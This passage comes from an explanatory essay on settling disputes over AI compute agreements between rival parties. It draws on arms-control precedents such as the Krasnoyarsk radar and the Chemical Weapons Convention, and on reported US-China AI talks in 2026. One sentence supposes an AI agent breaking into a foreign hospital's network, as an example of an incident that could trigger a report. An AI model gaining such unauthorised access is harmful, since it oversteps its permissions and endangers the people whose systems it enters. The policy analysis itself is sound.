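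4. **Report the facts.** The panel states what failed, which explanations it has excluded and how confident it is.
5. **Rule.** A separate body decides whether A broke its promise, and applies consequences that A and B agreed on in advance.

The early stages should reveal little, because most parties that reach them may be honest and because B might otherwise raise alarms just to see more of A's records. A has a reason to stall. If the five stages take four weeks and A keeps training, it will do almost a quarter of the amount of training that requires notice. A and B could agree to stop the disputed run at the third stage, by which time the simplest innocent explanations have been ruled out.

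Cankaya's requirement that the procedure must end in a finding of error or malice seems too strict. If somebody may have bypassed a tap, disclosure can't recover the missing traffic. The ruling body therefore needs a third verdict, "unresolved", with a consequence such as more frequent checks for the next six months. If A collects many of these verdicts, the response should be stronger.

### Who decides?

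Arms control usually separates the people who collect evidence from those who judge it. For Ifft, monitoring means gathering data relevant to an obligation, while verification involves a political judgement about whether a state is complying. Inspectors may report an "ambiguity" but not a "violation". This makes visits less confrontational and allows for the possibility that a judgement needs evidence the inspectors never saw.

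The main arms-control agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union, or later Russia, had no neutral judge. Each side judged the other and discussed complaints in joint commissions, which met in secret and could use classified information. Ifft considers these commissions generally effective. The one for START, a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, produced more than 100 agreements and joint statements. Such a commission isn't an adjudicator under the three-class scheme, though, because it can't rule against a member that disagrees.

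The Krasnoyarsk radar shows how long a dispute can last. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed each side to build new early-warning radars only at the edge of its territory, facing outwards. In 1983 American satellites spotted a huge radar under construction deep inside Siberia. The Soviet Union claimed it was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty permitted, and Ifft notes that some people in the West found this plausible. The Soviet government did not admit the violation until 1989.

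Everyone agreed that the radar existed, but they disagreed about its purpose, which a photograph couldn't settle. Similarly, A could admit that 25,000 chips ran for four months but claim that the work was experiments that don't count towards the limit. A and B can prevent some of these disputes by basing their rules on what the chips did rather than what the work was for.

Measurements can cause similar trouble. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty limited the explosive yield of underground nuclear tests. According to Ifft, the seismic data from Soviet tests were clear, but converting them into yields was difficult and led to accusations that may not always have been fair. B would face the same problem when estimating the utilisation of A's chips.

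Treaties with many members often have a council to assess compliance. The Chemical Weapons Convention has an Executive Council, and its members can refer grave cases to the General Assembly and the Security Council. Only the Security Council's decisions bind states. As permanent members, the United States and China can each veto those decisions, so the Security Council couldn't rule against either over AI without that state's consent.

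International bodies can still give smaller states an opinion more credible than a rival's accusation. Ifft thinks this became clear after the United States invaded Iraq in 2003 and found no weapons of mass destruction. He advises such bodies to be careful about certifying compliance, because they may have missed a site or visited it at the wrong time. They can more safely report that they found no evidence for a particular accusation, which also helps a falsely accused state.

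A formal power to investigate may have little effect if using it is too embarrassing. Scher observes that no state has ever demanded a short-notice inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. This may be because a demand amounts to a public accusation, and the accuser looks foolish if the inspectors find nothing. A and B could reduce this problem by scheduling some surprise inspections at random. B could then request one without publicly revealing that it suspected A.

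Ifft would try quiet consultation before any public accusation. He also suggests a settlement like those in some civil lawsuits, in which a party agrees to stop doing something without admitting guilt. That could end a minor dispute quickly, but it would be a poor outcome if A had already finished the forbidden model and only had to promise not to train another. The response should depend on how serious the breach is. Ifft distinguishes missed deadlines and incorrect paperwork from violations that could change the military balance.

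### What the United States and China have agreed

If A and B are companies, they could name a panel in a contract and ask a court to enforce its decisions. Rival governments have no comparable forum for disputes about AI. The closest is a dialogue between the United States and China, which began in September 2026 during trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

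At a summit later that month, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), while Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) calls it a dialogue on artificial intelligence. Both accounts say its purpose is to exchange views on risks and benefits, and neither mentions a limit on compute, a required test or a way to settle complaints.

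On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the US and China to share best practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). That could eventually help them agree on a test suite, but it doesn't oblige either country to run one. The Taiwanese news site udn reported that the next round of talks was set for 27 November (*中美人工智慧對話 登場*).

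The two governments could use the incident channel early in a dispute, when one side asks the other to explain something, but only after they decide what to report. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says each country first needs rules requiring its own companies to report serious incidents. The two governments then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one alerts the other.

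Triolo thinks a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese hospital's network, Beijing would have to work out whether the break-in was deliberate. A prompt call from Washington might help persuade Beijing that it was an accident, but a government that had ordered the attack could make the same call. To tell the difference, China would need the agent's logs, which the United States might not want to share.

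Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said the September results might already be close to the most that the current relationship allows. Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, where Xi called for more coordination to guard against AI safety risks (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)). Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, a move China opposed.

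Bessent later said that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, and both must still decide which military operations the understanding covers and how much human involvement is enough.
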